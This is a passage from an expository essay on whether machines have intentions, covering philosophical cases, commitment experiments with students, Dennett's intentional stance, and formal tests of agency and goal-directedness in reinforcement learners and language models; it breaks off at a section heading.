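An event can also satisfy a desire without satisfying the intention that went with it. The philosopher John Searle discussed a case, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1966, in which a nephew sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew's desire for his uncle's death is satisfied. But an intention must, in Searle's words, be "satisfied in the right way", and the nephew's was not, because the death did not come about through his plan.

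A reward function defined on outcomes gives the accident the same score as a successful murder. We could instead reward the nephew only for a death that follows his plan, but then the accident would earn no reward even though it produced the outcome he wanted. To describe him properly, we need both the outcome he wanted and the plan he adopted.

The case is difficult for an observer who infers intentions by inverse planning, because the car's path into the uncle is what we would expect from a driver who meant to run him over. An observer who knew what the nephew wanted, but not that he had failed to recognise the pedestrian, would probably infer, wrongly, that he meant to run his uncle over.

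### Means and side effects

An agent usually foresees more results than it intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends both the payment, which is his end, and the burning of the garage, which is his means. The loss of the car is a side effect that he expects but does not intend.

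The difference affects what Bob would do if something went wrong. He would relight the fire if it went out, but he would not try to bring Alice's car back if she drove away before the fire started. Cohen and Levesque designed their logic so that an agent need not intend every side effect it foresees.

The law sometimes counts side effects as intended. Ward and colleagues summarise work by Hal Ashton, who distinguishes direct intent from indirect intent. Indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, whether or not they want anyone to die.

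### Pushed off course

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people commit themselves even when nobody asks them to. Fifty students at Zhejiang University used the arrow keys to steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to one of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to get there in as few steps as possible, with no mention of intentions. The students were also warned that the character had a 10 per cent chance of drifting to a nearby square at each step.

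In the last of ten rounds, the drift was planned rather than random. When the character first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program cancelled that move and put the character one square the other way. The restaurant the participant had chosen was now two steps further away than the other. An agent that valued both equally should have switched, and a simulated reward maximiser did so in all 50 of its runs. But 35 of the 50 people carried on to their first choice.

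Some of the random drifts in earlier rounds had a similar effect. In a second experiment, with 20 students and walls on the grid, the last push left the two restaurants equally far away.

| Position after the push | People who kept to their first choice | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| First choice two steps further, deliberate push | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| First choice further, random push | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
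| Both equally far, random push | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Both equally far, deliberate push, with walls | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The figures for random pushes count rounds rather than people. None of the 50 students in the first experiment suspected that the last push was deliberate. But carrying on had nearly always been the best response to a drift in the first nine rounds, so some students may have carried on after the last push out of habit, without checking which restaurant was nearer.

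Habit is less likely to explain what people did at crossroads. In the second experiment, the walls sometimes left participants a choice between two equally good paths. One was a shortest route to only one restaurant, and the other kept both within reach. When participants reached the crossroads after four steps, they chose the one-restaurant path about 86 per cent of the time. The reward maximiser chose the two paths equally often. Cheng and colleagues compare this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

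An online experiment repeated the test and found a smaller preference for the closed path, which people took 64 per cent of the time after four steps. When the choice came at the very start, they took it only 34 per cent of the time. A second group had the same walls, but the restaurants were moved slightly so that both paths stayed open. This group's choices did not differ reliably from chance, so the layout of the walls does not explain the result. People seem to keep their options open until they have decided, and then close them.

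In the last experiment, 20 students collected dots in a game like Pac-Man. Two dots were on the screen at a time, and a new one appeared whenever the player took one. When the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time, according to the fitted model. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new one. They had apparently begun to plan for the second dot before reaching the first.

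### What commitment leaves in a trajectory

An agent that takes the shortest route to A looks the same whether or not it has ruled out B. The difference appears when something disturbs the agent or gives it an attractive alternative.

Even then, someone who keeps walking to A after being pushed towards B may be committed to A, or may simply like it more. A pure reward maximiser would also keep going if A were worth more than the two extra steps. The observer can distinguish the two by comparing occasions when the agent reaches the same square after heading for different goals. An agent that simply prefers A should choose it from that square every time, whereas a committed agent should tend to continue to whichever goal it was already heading for.

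This makes people's goals easier to infer in some situations. Cheng and colleagues gave the crossroads trajectories to an inverse-planning model, which identified people's destinations sooner than those of the simulated reward maximiser. People had taken the path that only made sense for one restaurant, while the reward maximiser was just as likely to take the path that suited both.

### Is commitment only another cost?

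A defender of reward models can reply that the simulated agent was too simple. For a real agent, changing destination and making a new plan both take effort, so staying with a slightly worse restaurant may be the best policy.

To build this into an MDP, we add the agent's current destination to the state and penalize switching. Suppose the penalty equals three steps and the decision after the push is a single softmax choice with β = 1. Switching to B saves two steps, one less than the penalty, so the agent stays with A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If both restaurants are equally far away, the probability is 0.95. These figures are close to the 70 and 95 per cent in the two experiments with deliberate pushes. But when random pushes left the distances equal, people kept to their first choice only 73 per cent of the time, so a single fixed penalty does not fit all the results.

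The crossroads are harder to explain in this way, because the open path does not force anyone to switch. An agent that picked a restaurant at random and stuck to it would have no reason to avoid that path, and would need it if it had picked the other restaurant. Cheng and colleagues also consider whether the closed path makes planning easier by leaving only one destination to think about. They point out that this does not explain why people preferred the open path at the start, and that working out which path is which also takes effort. Planning on an empty grid is easy in any case. They also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children aged four to six chose between simple tasks, such as helping a hungry kitten or helping a lost one, and tended to keep to their choice even after it became the more demanding one.

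They suggest that people commit, even when alone, partly to make their actions understandable, as they would when working with others. They describe a follow-up study in which people persevered more when someone was watching. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues pursue the same idea in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* by varying the social setting. There is also evidence that commitment takes mental control. In *The development of commitment* (2023), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues studied 50 children aged five and six. They report that six-year-olds committed themselves much as adults do but five-year-olds did not, and that commitment was associated with better executive control.

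Cheng and colleagues expect a full theory of intention to be consistent with limited computing power. This need not count against the existence of intentions. The richer MDP works only because its state now includes the destination the agent has settled on, which plays much of the role Bratman gives to an intention. The costs explain why a rational agent would have such a state, so the reply is stronger against the claim that commitment is irrational than against the claim that intentions exist.

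### A definition for machines

Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good if that outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did. The outcome was then the agent's reason for acting as it did. Their definition doesn't mention commitment.

Suppose a dot gets 20 points for reaching A, which is behind a closed door, and loses 1 point per step. A floor plate opens the door and also turns on a light. The route over the plate takes 10 steps, so the dot ends with 10 points. Walking straight to the door takes 4 steps, but the door stays shut and the dot ends with −4. We now guarantee each of the plate's effects in turn, whichever route the dot takes, and calculate what the straight route would be worth.

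| Outcome secured anyway | Total for the straight route | As good as 10? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dot gets to A | 16 | Yes | Intended, as the end |
| The door is open | 16 | Yes | Intended, as a means |
| The light is on | −4 | No | Foreseen side effect |

Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her, being on the list is worth nothing and the donation costs 4, so donating is worth 5. If one benefit were secured even without a donation, keeping the money would be worth only 3, but if any two were secured, it would be worth 6. The full definition therefore considers securing sets of outcomes. An outcome is intended if it belongs to a set that is enough to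 change the choice, but would not be enough with any outcome removed. Alice therefore intends all three benefits but not joining the mailing list, which no such set needs.

The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. The nephew did not know the pedestrian was his uncle, so according to his beliefs the crash could not kill his uncle, and he did not intend his uncle's death.

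An observer usually cannot see that picture, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. The dot skips the plate if someone props the door open, but still goes to the plate if someone turns on the light. The two versions agree for an agent that would act optimally after any such change and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, since many things change their behaviour when their surroundings change.

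The test can also mislead if the agent learns something from an outcome being secured. Suppose the dot has learned that the door is usually open when the light is on. When someone turns on the light, the dot skips the plate, and an observer who did not know about this belief would conclude that the dot had been trying to turn on the light.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts. Ward and colleagues define the second, while Cheng and colleagues' pushes test for the first. Ward and colleagues say their definition also captures commitment, because it applies to a whole policy, which fixes the agent's later decisions. But a policy can include changing course. While the simulated reward maximiser is walking to restaurant A, it intends to reach A by their definition, because it would have no reason to keep walking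 if someone had already secured its meal there. Yet a single push can send it to B instead, under the same policy.

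## The view that a machine has the intentions that best explain its behaviour

According to interpretationism, a machine's materials and inner workings affect whether it has intentions only by affecting what it does. Daniel Dennett developed this view over decades, and several recent mathematical definitions of an agent start from his work.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's structure, as when we predict the path of a falling stone. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing how it keeps time. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its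 situation, and predict that it will do what serves those wants.

A chess program shows why the third strategy is useful. Its opponents can't calculate the currents in its chips, but they can ask what a sensible player would do next. This takes less work because it relies on an extra assumption. In a passage included in Stich (2011), *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Dennett explains that we assume the computer's programming is rational, as well as that nothing has malfunctioned. The prediction is also less exact. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three moves out of 30.

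### Patterns that are really there

A critic could take the intentional stance when playing a chess program and still deny that the program wants to win, because a useful description can be false. Dennett replies that the stance works because it picks out a pattern in the program's behaviour, and he offers a test of whether a pattern is real.

Dennett's example is a set of six frames, each containing 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form black bars. It added more random error to some frames than to others. Sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions often takes fewer. Each exception can be identified with ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots takes about 90 bits plus a short rule. In the frame with the most errors, the bars disappear and the rule saves no bits.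 For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

We can apply the same test to a path. Suppose a dot takes 20 steps through a maze, each in one of eight directions. Listing the steps takes 60 bits. But someone who knows the maze and the starting square, and has a program for finding shortest routes, may need only the goal, which 8 bits can specify if the maze has 153 squares. Each step off the shortest route has to be listed as an exception, and a dot that wanders at random has so many exceptions that naming a goal saves no bits.

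Dennett calls his position "mild realism". It lies between Jerry Fodor's view, on which beliefs must be structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty's, on which the pattern exists only in the minds of observers. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists take seriously because they summarise real forces. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to science.

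Robert Nozick's objection to Dennett involves an extraterrestrial that could predict everything from physics alone and would never need the intentional stance. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains that Dennett thinks such a being would still miss something real. It could calculate the dot's path from every square in the maze without noticing that all these paths are ways of getting to the same place.

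The best argument that a machine really has the intentions we attribute to it is that we also judge other people's intentions by their behaviour. People understood each other's intentions long before anyone knew about neurons. If attributing intentions to a machine explains its behaviour as well as it does for people, and in as wide a range of situations, anyone who denies that the machine has those intentions must say what is missing.

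### Agents and devices

Inverse planning turns the intentional stance into a calculation. The model of the maze represents what the agent believes about its surroundings, the rewards represent what it wants, and the softmax rule represents how rationally it acts. The method then uses Bayes' rule to find the goal that best predicts the agent's movements. Because it assumes that whatever is moving has a goal, it would assign one even to a falling stone.

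To decide whether the intentional stance is worth taking, we need a rival description. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system either as an agent, by the goal it pursues, or as a device, by the output it gives for each input. If both descriptions are equally likely at first, the probability that the system is an agent is:

P(agent|path) = P(path|agent) / (P(path|agent) + P(path|device))

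Human observers may make a similar comparison when they decide whether a shape is animate, but Orseau and colleagues designed theirs for an artificial observer.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps towards it. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so a device could follow any of over 200 trillion fixed rules. The calculation averages over all the goals an agent could have and all the rules a device could follow, so neither explanation gains an advantage just by having more ways to fit a path. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

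| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reaction to nearby squares was unlikely to lead there.

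The result also depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents always keep the same goal, but like an agent if the observer assumed that they can occasionally change it.

The odds in favour of an agent also depend on how the observer measures simplicity. A program describing a device can contain a planner and a goal, so if only the program's length counts, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount to that length. This limits the odds in favour of an agent, however long the path is. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well. The distinction between agents and devices is then useful mainly to observers with limited computing power, and Nozick's extraterrestrial has no such limit.

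### Changing what actions do

A system can produce a good result by accident, as when a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if its customers became less sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

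The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only 75 per cent of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30.

Suppose the ice changes so that 75 per cent of the time the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it headed for. Heading left then gives it the better chance of reaching the cheese, 0.70. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts heading left has adapted to the change in what its actions do, but someone who saw only which way it headed might think it had lost interest in the cheese.

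This test also explains why the cardboard triangles in the 1944 film had no goals of their own, even though attributing goals to them explained everything they did. If we had jammed the door while the film was playing, the large triangle would have moved as before. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems, calling it "functional agency" and separating it from questions about experience.

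### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett's view suggests that having a goal is a matter of degree, because an attribution can be more or less useful for prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, much as a reward does. For a single choice among n options, the score is:

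Score = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n)]

P_β(choice) is the probability that the softmax rule assigns to the option the system chose. The second term subtracts the score of a random guess. MacDermott and colleagues use the softmax rule because it is the most random way of achieving a given average utility, as the principle of maximum entropy requires.

Suppose the utility function gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a system goes left 88 per cent of the time. The best value of β is about 2, at which the rule also predicts left 88 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's choices is then 0.88 ln 0.88 + 0.12 ln 0.12 = −0.37, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The score is the difference between the unrounded values, 0.33 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural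 logarithms.

| How often the system goes left | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 88% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Scores from separate choices add up. Over ten such choices, a system that goes left 88 per cent of the time scores an average of 3.3 nats, equivalent to odds of about 26 to 1 that it is pursuing this goal rather than choosing at random.

Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. A system that reliably does the worst thing scores as highly as one that reliably does the best, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases. The score therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity about what an agent values.

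They also scored simulated agents that had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. A policy that followed the best one but had a 10 per cent chance of making a random move at each step scored 2.4 on the true rewards. This is probably because disastrous mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones under the softmax rule, but not when moves are random. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal.

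### A device stuck on "left"

A broken device that always goes left gets the maximum score of 0.69, which is higher than the score of an agent that prefers left but sometimes slips. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the utility function can reward the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

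They solve this by scoring the system on the results of its actions. Suppose we put cheese on the left or right at random and let the utility depend only on whether the system gets it. The stuck device gets the cheese half the time, the same as if it chose at random, so it scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

But the observer has to choose the right outcomes to measure. A machine that reliably pursued something nobody had thought of could score close to 0. The situations also have to vary enough. If the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is, a machine that seeks yellow things gets the same score as one that seeks cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate such goals. We could paint the cheese blue, for example, and see whether the machine still seeks it.

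### Thermostats and lookup tables

We can predict a thermostat's behaviour very well by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Critics argue that this view therefore sets too low a standard for having a goal. Dennett accepts that the thermostat has a goal and calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues point out that the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the description in terms of wanting, so that description adds almost nothing.

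Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which permits talk of beliefs and wants only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The thermostat fails this condition because a single switch explains everything it does. A hungry bear may dig, climb a tree or wait by a river, and these actions are united by leading to food, so the rule lets us say that the bear wants food.

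Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat for another reason. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it do together count as an agent.

Ned Block's lookup table is a harder case. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table that its programmers filled in beforehand. A smaller table could guide a dot through a maze. If the maze has 153 squares and ten places where a wall may or may not stand, there are 1,024 possible mazes, and about 157,000 entries would be enough to send the dot to A by a shortest route from any square in any of them. The description "It wants to reach A" is much shorter than the table, so by Dennett's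 test the pattern is real.

Testing the dot in more of these mazes won't show that a table is moving it, but an intervention might. If we reverse the controls so that "east" moves the dot west, a planner that learns of the change can adjust, while the table will send the dot the wrong way. But a larger table could include entries for reversed controls and for any other changes listed in advance.

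An interpretationist can accept that such a table has goals. Orseau and colleagues make a similar argument about part of the Go program AlphaGo, a neural network that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Alternatively, an interpretationist can follow Kenton and colleagues and count whatever filled in the table as part of the agent, since that process had to work out the routes. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer adapt once training stops.

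Nobody could build Block's table, because a hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand can form 10³⁰⁰ sequences, and even the small fraction that make sense would be too many to store. A real machine that responds sensibly in a wide range of new situations must therefore use a method that needs less storage than a table of answers. This makes behaviour good evidence in practice, but it doesn't refute Block's claim that what happens inside the machine matters in principle.

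### Who chooses the frame?

All these tests require the observer to make choices first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on the frame:

- An agent has a boundary, but a person using a stick could be an agent with or without the stick.
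- An agent is the source of its actions, but which part of a system counts as the source depends on the variables in the observer's causal model.
- An agent has goals, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so.
- An agent adapts, but a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs can count as adaptive or not.

The thermostat illustrates the first problem, since Kenton and colleagues' verdict changes when the boundary includes its designers. MacDermott and colleagues report another example, in which Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in a model of a mouse and its cheese if some variables are labelled "mechanism", but not in essentially the same model without those labels.

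Interpretationism is compatible with agency depending on the frame. A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but it has only one correct value once we choose. Similarly, observers who score the stuck device on its own moves all get 0.69, and those who score it on the cheese all get 0.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument does not establish this, because two frames can give different verdicts without being equally good. They mention that Dennett's view suggests choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system. That will not always determine which frame to choose, because a repairer and a user may want to predict different things about the same machine.

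### Intentions and language models

The three formal methods test for goals, but having a goal is not enough to have an intention. An interpretationist can extend the approach by testing whether a model in which the machine has committed to a plan predicts its behaviour better than one in which it only has desires. By this standard, the students who kept walking to their first restaurant after a push had intentions, and a machine that behaved the same way would too.

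In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that language models resemble printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They partly defend this idea, arguing that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. The idea is harder to defend when a model seems to refer to something new, for example by inventing a name for a thing that no author has mentioned. Interpretationism offers a simple explanation, that the model intends the name to refer to that thing. Those who reject interpretationism need an alternative that explains as much.

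*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain what language models do, even though the physical and design stances remain possible. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require more than useful explanations. They consider whether the models have internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

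For an interpretationist, people's willingness to attribute intentions to a machine is not enough to show that it has them. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding, but that impression is a poor guide to what the program will say in a longer conversation. Language models sustain the impression for much longer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even consistent conversation does not show that users are right to credit the models with understanding, and that better performance may only strengthen the illusion.

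## The views that intentions need inner states, or are projected by observers

Interpretationists hold that a machine has intentions if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Two other views deny this. On the inner-state view, an intention is an inner state that represents an outcome and causes action because it represents that outcome. On the projection view, people who say that a machine wants something are habitually describing it in the terms they use for each other, so what they say is evidence about them and not about the machine. These two views are compatible, since someone could argue that chatbots lack the right inner states and that habit explains why people think otherwise.

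### A learner and its mimic

The best argument for the inner-state view is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) compares a machine that learns from reward with one that learns to copy the first machine.

Suppose a dot keeps arriving at a fork in a maze. One passage leads straight to a crumb worth 2 points. The other is a corridor two steps long, with nothing after the first step and cheese worth 10 points after the second. The dot uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After every step, it corrects the estimate for that step in proportion to the temporal difference error:

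R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here R is the reward the dot has just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′,a′) is the dot's estimate for the best action in the new state. If γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each correction is half the error, the estimates for the corridor change as follows.

| | First step into the corridor | Second step, to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
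| After one trip | 0 | 5 |
| After two trips | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three trips | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Eventually | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, only the step that reaches the cheese gains value. On the second trip, some of that value passes back to the step before it. That earlier step now has a higher value for the dot than the crumb does, although it has never earned a point directly.

Suppose that an engineer records what the dot does in every state and trains a second machine, the mimic, on the record. This is supervised learning, in which the feedback after each output is the correct answer. The mimic also enters the corridor, but it was trained only on the record of a machine that had found the cheese, and the cheese itself played no part in its training. If both machines then stop learning, they will behave alike no matter how anyone moves the cheese or rewires the controls. Butlin concludes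 that the learner has a goal and the mimic does not.

But this conclusion depends on the machines' histories, not on what they contain now. If both are neural networks, the mimic could in principle end up with exactly the same connections as the learner, and Butlin's account would still count only the learner as an agent. He similarly accepts that "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of a person formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. The example of the two machines is therefore better evidence that goals require a certain history than that they require a certain inner state.

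Comparing a planner with a table of moves illustrates the inner-state view better. Both may send the dot down the corridor, but only the planner contains a representation of the cheese at the far end that helps produce the move.

### What the state must represent

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to specify when a state causes behaviour because of what it represents. In an example of Dretske's that Butlin describes, a bird learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to cause pecking, partly because it is correlated with red pellets. Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action.

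Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions would make AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, an agent. Training links one pattern of activity to the label "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, yet AlexNet isn't trying to achieve anything. The conditions also don't require the bird to represent an outcome. Its visual state is about the pellet in front of it, so the state is more like a belief than an intention.

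Butlin's solution is to require that the system use information about how its outputs change the situations it faces next, and that its learning tend to increase reward over a series of those situations. Q-learning meets this requirement, but AlexNet and the mimic do not. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also fails, because its choices don't change what it faces next.

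A language model trained only to predict the next word also fails, since its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees. Chatbots trained further by reinforcement learning are a less clear case. Each word the model produces changes the text it has to continue, and if the reward depends on the complete reply, the model can learn to choose words for what they make possible later. But if we count the whole reply as one output and the exchange ends there, the task looks more like choosing a slot machine.

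Other authors require a model of the world. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require action to be grounded in beliefs and desires and coherent with a model of the world.

Even a machine that represents outcomes might not act much like an agent. Suppose a dot starts halfway between A and B, and the goals of reaching A and reaching B alternately control its movement. It steps towards A, then back towards B, and never reaches either, although a represented goal causes every step. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that accounts based on real inner representations must therefore also require coherence, meaning that the system has some way to stop one action from undoing another. Interpretationists don't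 have to add this requirement, because they attribute goals only where the behaviour already forms a coherent pattern. One way for an agent to meet the requirement is to commit to a plan.

### A value function does not name the cheese

Some trained machines have an explicit value function. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games at a human level, estimates the future score after each possible joystick action and takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates cause its behaviour and result from its earlier successes and failures. DQN therefore meets both Dretske's and Butlin's requirements.

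But its estimates don't represent what it will achieve. The dot's estimate of 9 for entering the corridor would be the same if the reward at the end were water. Suppose someone removes the cheese and places the dot one step from the end of the corridor several times, so that it learns that the last step is now worthless. When the dot is put back at the fork, it still enters the corridor, because its estimate for entering is still 9 and is corrected only when it enters again.

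A machine that plans with a learned model would take the crumb at once. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state, then calculates the results of every sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead. Once it has corrected the entry for the cheese, its calculation at the fork gives 0 for the corridor and 2 for the crumb. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), argues that such machines can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

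Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a machine without a model can have intentions too. They compare it to a person acting from habit, who may act intentionally without deliberating. They also point out that laws against deception and some anti-competitive conduct depend on intent, and would be unenforceable against algorithms if nobody could identify the algorithms' intent.

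One weakness of the comparison with habit is that the dot never decided to get the cheese. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some time. A driver who takes the usual road to work without thinking meets this condition, having once decided to go to work there. Ashton and Franklin also quote a legal definition under which someone who intends an outcome must want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An estimate of 9 points is not obviously a belief about any particular outcome.

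### Trained on reward, with no record of reward

A network trained on reward need not contain even an explicit value function. Suppose that going left always earns 1 point and going right earns nothing. A Q-learner's estimate for left settles at 1, because that is what left is worth. Another common method adjusts the machine's choices directly. It stores a number, θ, that sets the probability of going left:

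P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

In a simple version of the method, each rewarded move to the left increases θ by 1 − P(left). Starting from 0, θ reaches about 4.6 after 100 rewarded moves and about 6.9 after 1,000. θ only determines how strongly the machine favours left. It can't be an estimate of what left is worth, because that is still 1 point.

An observer using inverse planning could describe this machine as valuing left 1 point more than right and choosing with a β of 4.6, and later 6.9. This description would predict its choices perfectly. But the machine doesn't store a value and a β separately, and it receives no reward after training.

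Engineers often train one network to act and a second to estimate value, and can then remove the second without changing what the first does. A large network might still develop its own estimates of value if they helped it act well. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has, because they cannot infer this from its training on reward.

| Requirement | Mimic | Network trained directly on reward | Q-learner | Learner that plans with a model |
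|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to respond to features of its situation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned from the later effects of its actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates how much reward each action will bring | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Represents what each action will lead to | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | Yes |

### Borrowed meaning

John Searle's objection applies even to the planner. A printed sentence about rain is about rain only because people read it that way, and Searle argued that the same is true of the symbols in a computer. In 1980 he imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers could convince people outside that the person understands Chinese, although the person has no idea what the characters mean. Searle concluded that running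 a program is not enough to make its symbols mean anything to the system running it. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, list him among those who treat intentionality, the property of being about something, as biological.

The objection is strongest when a programmer has supplied the symbols. If someone writes "cheese" beside an entry in a planner's table, we could change the label to "water" and the program would run as before. But a trained machine learns its own entries. Several philosophers hold that a history of learning or natural selection can give a state its own meaning, because the state performs its function only when it corresponds to the right thing in the world. On this account, a learned entry could be about the end of the corridor whatever anyone calls it.

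Dretske himself did not draw this conclusion about machines. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because he thought that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about networks that learn. Systems like DQN make the second claim hard to defend. Showing that machines can learn does not refute Searle's further claim that meaning depends on biology, but that claim needs a separate argument, and the example of borrowed meaning doesn't provide one.

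Meaningful words also don't guarantee an intention to say something. Freire and colleagues describe an argument by Grindrod that a language model's words have meaning because the model produces them by using a relation between its inner states and the world. They reply that even if this is right, it does not show that the model uses that relation intentionally.

### What people say about robots

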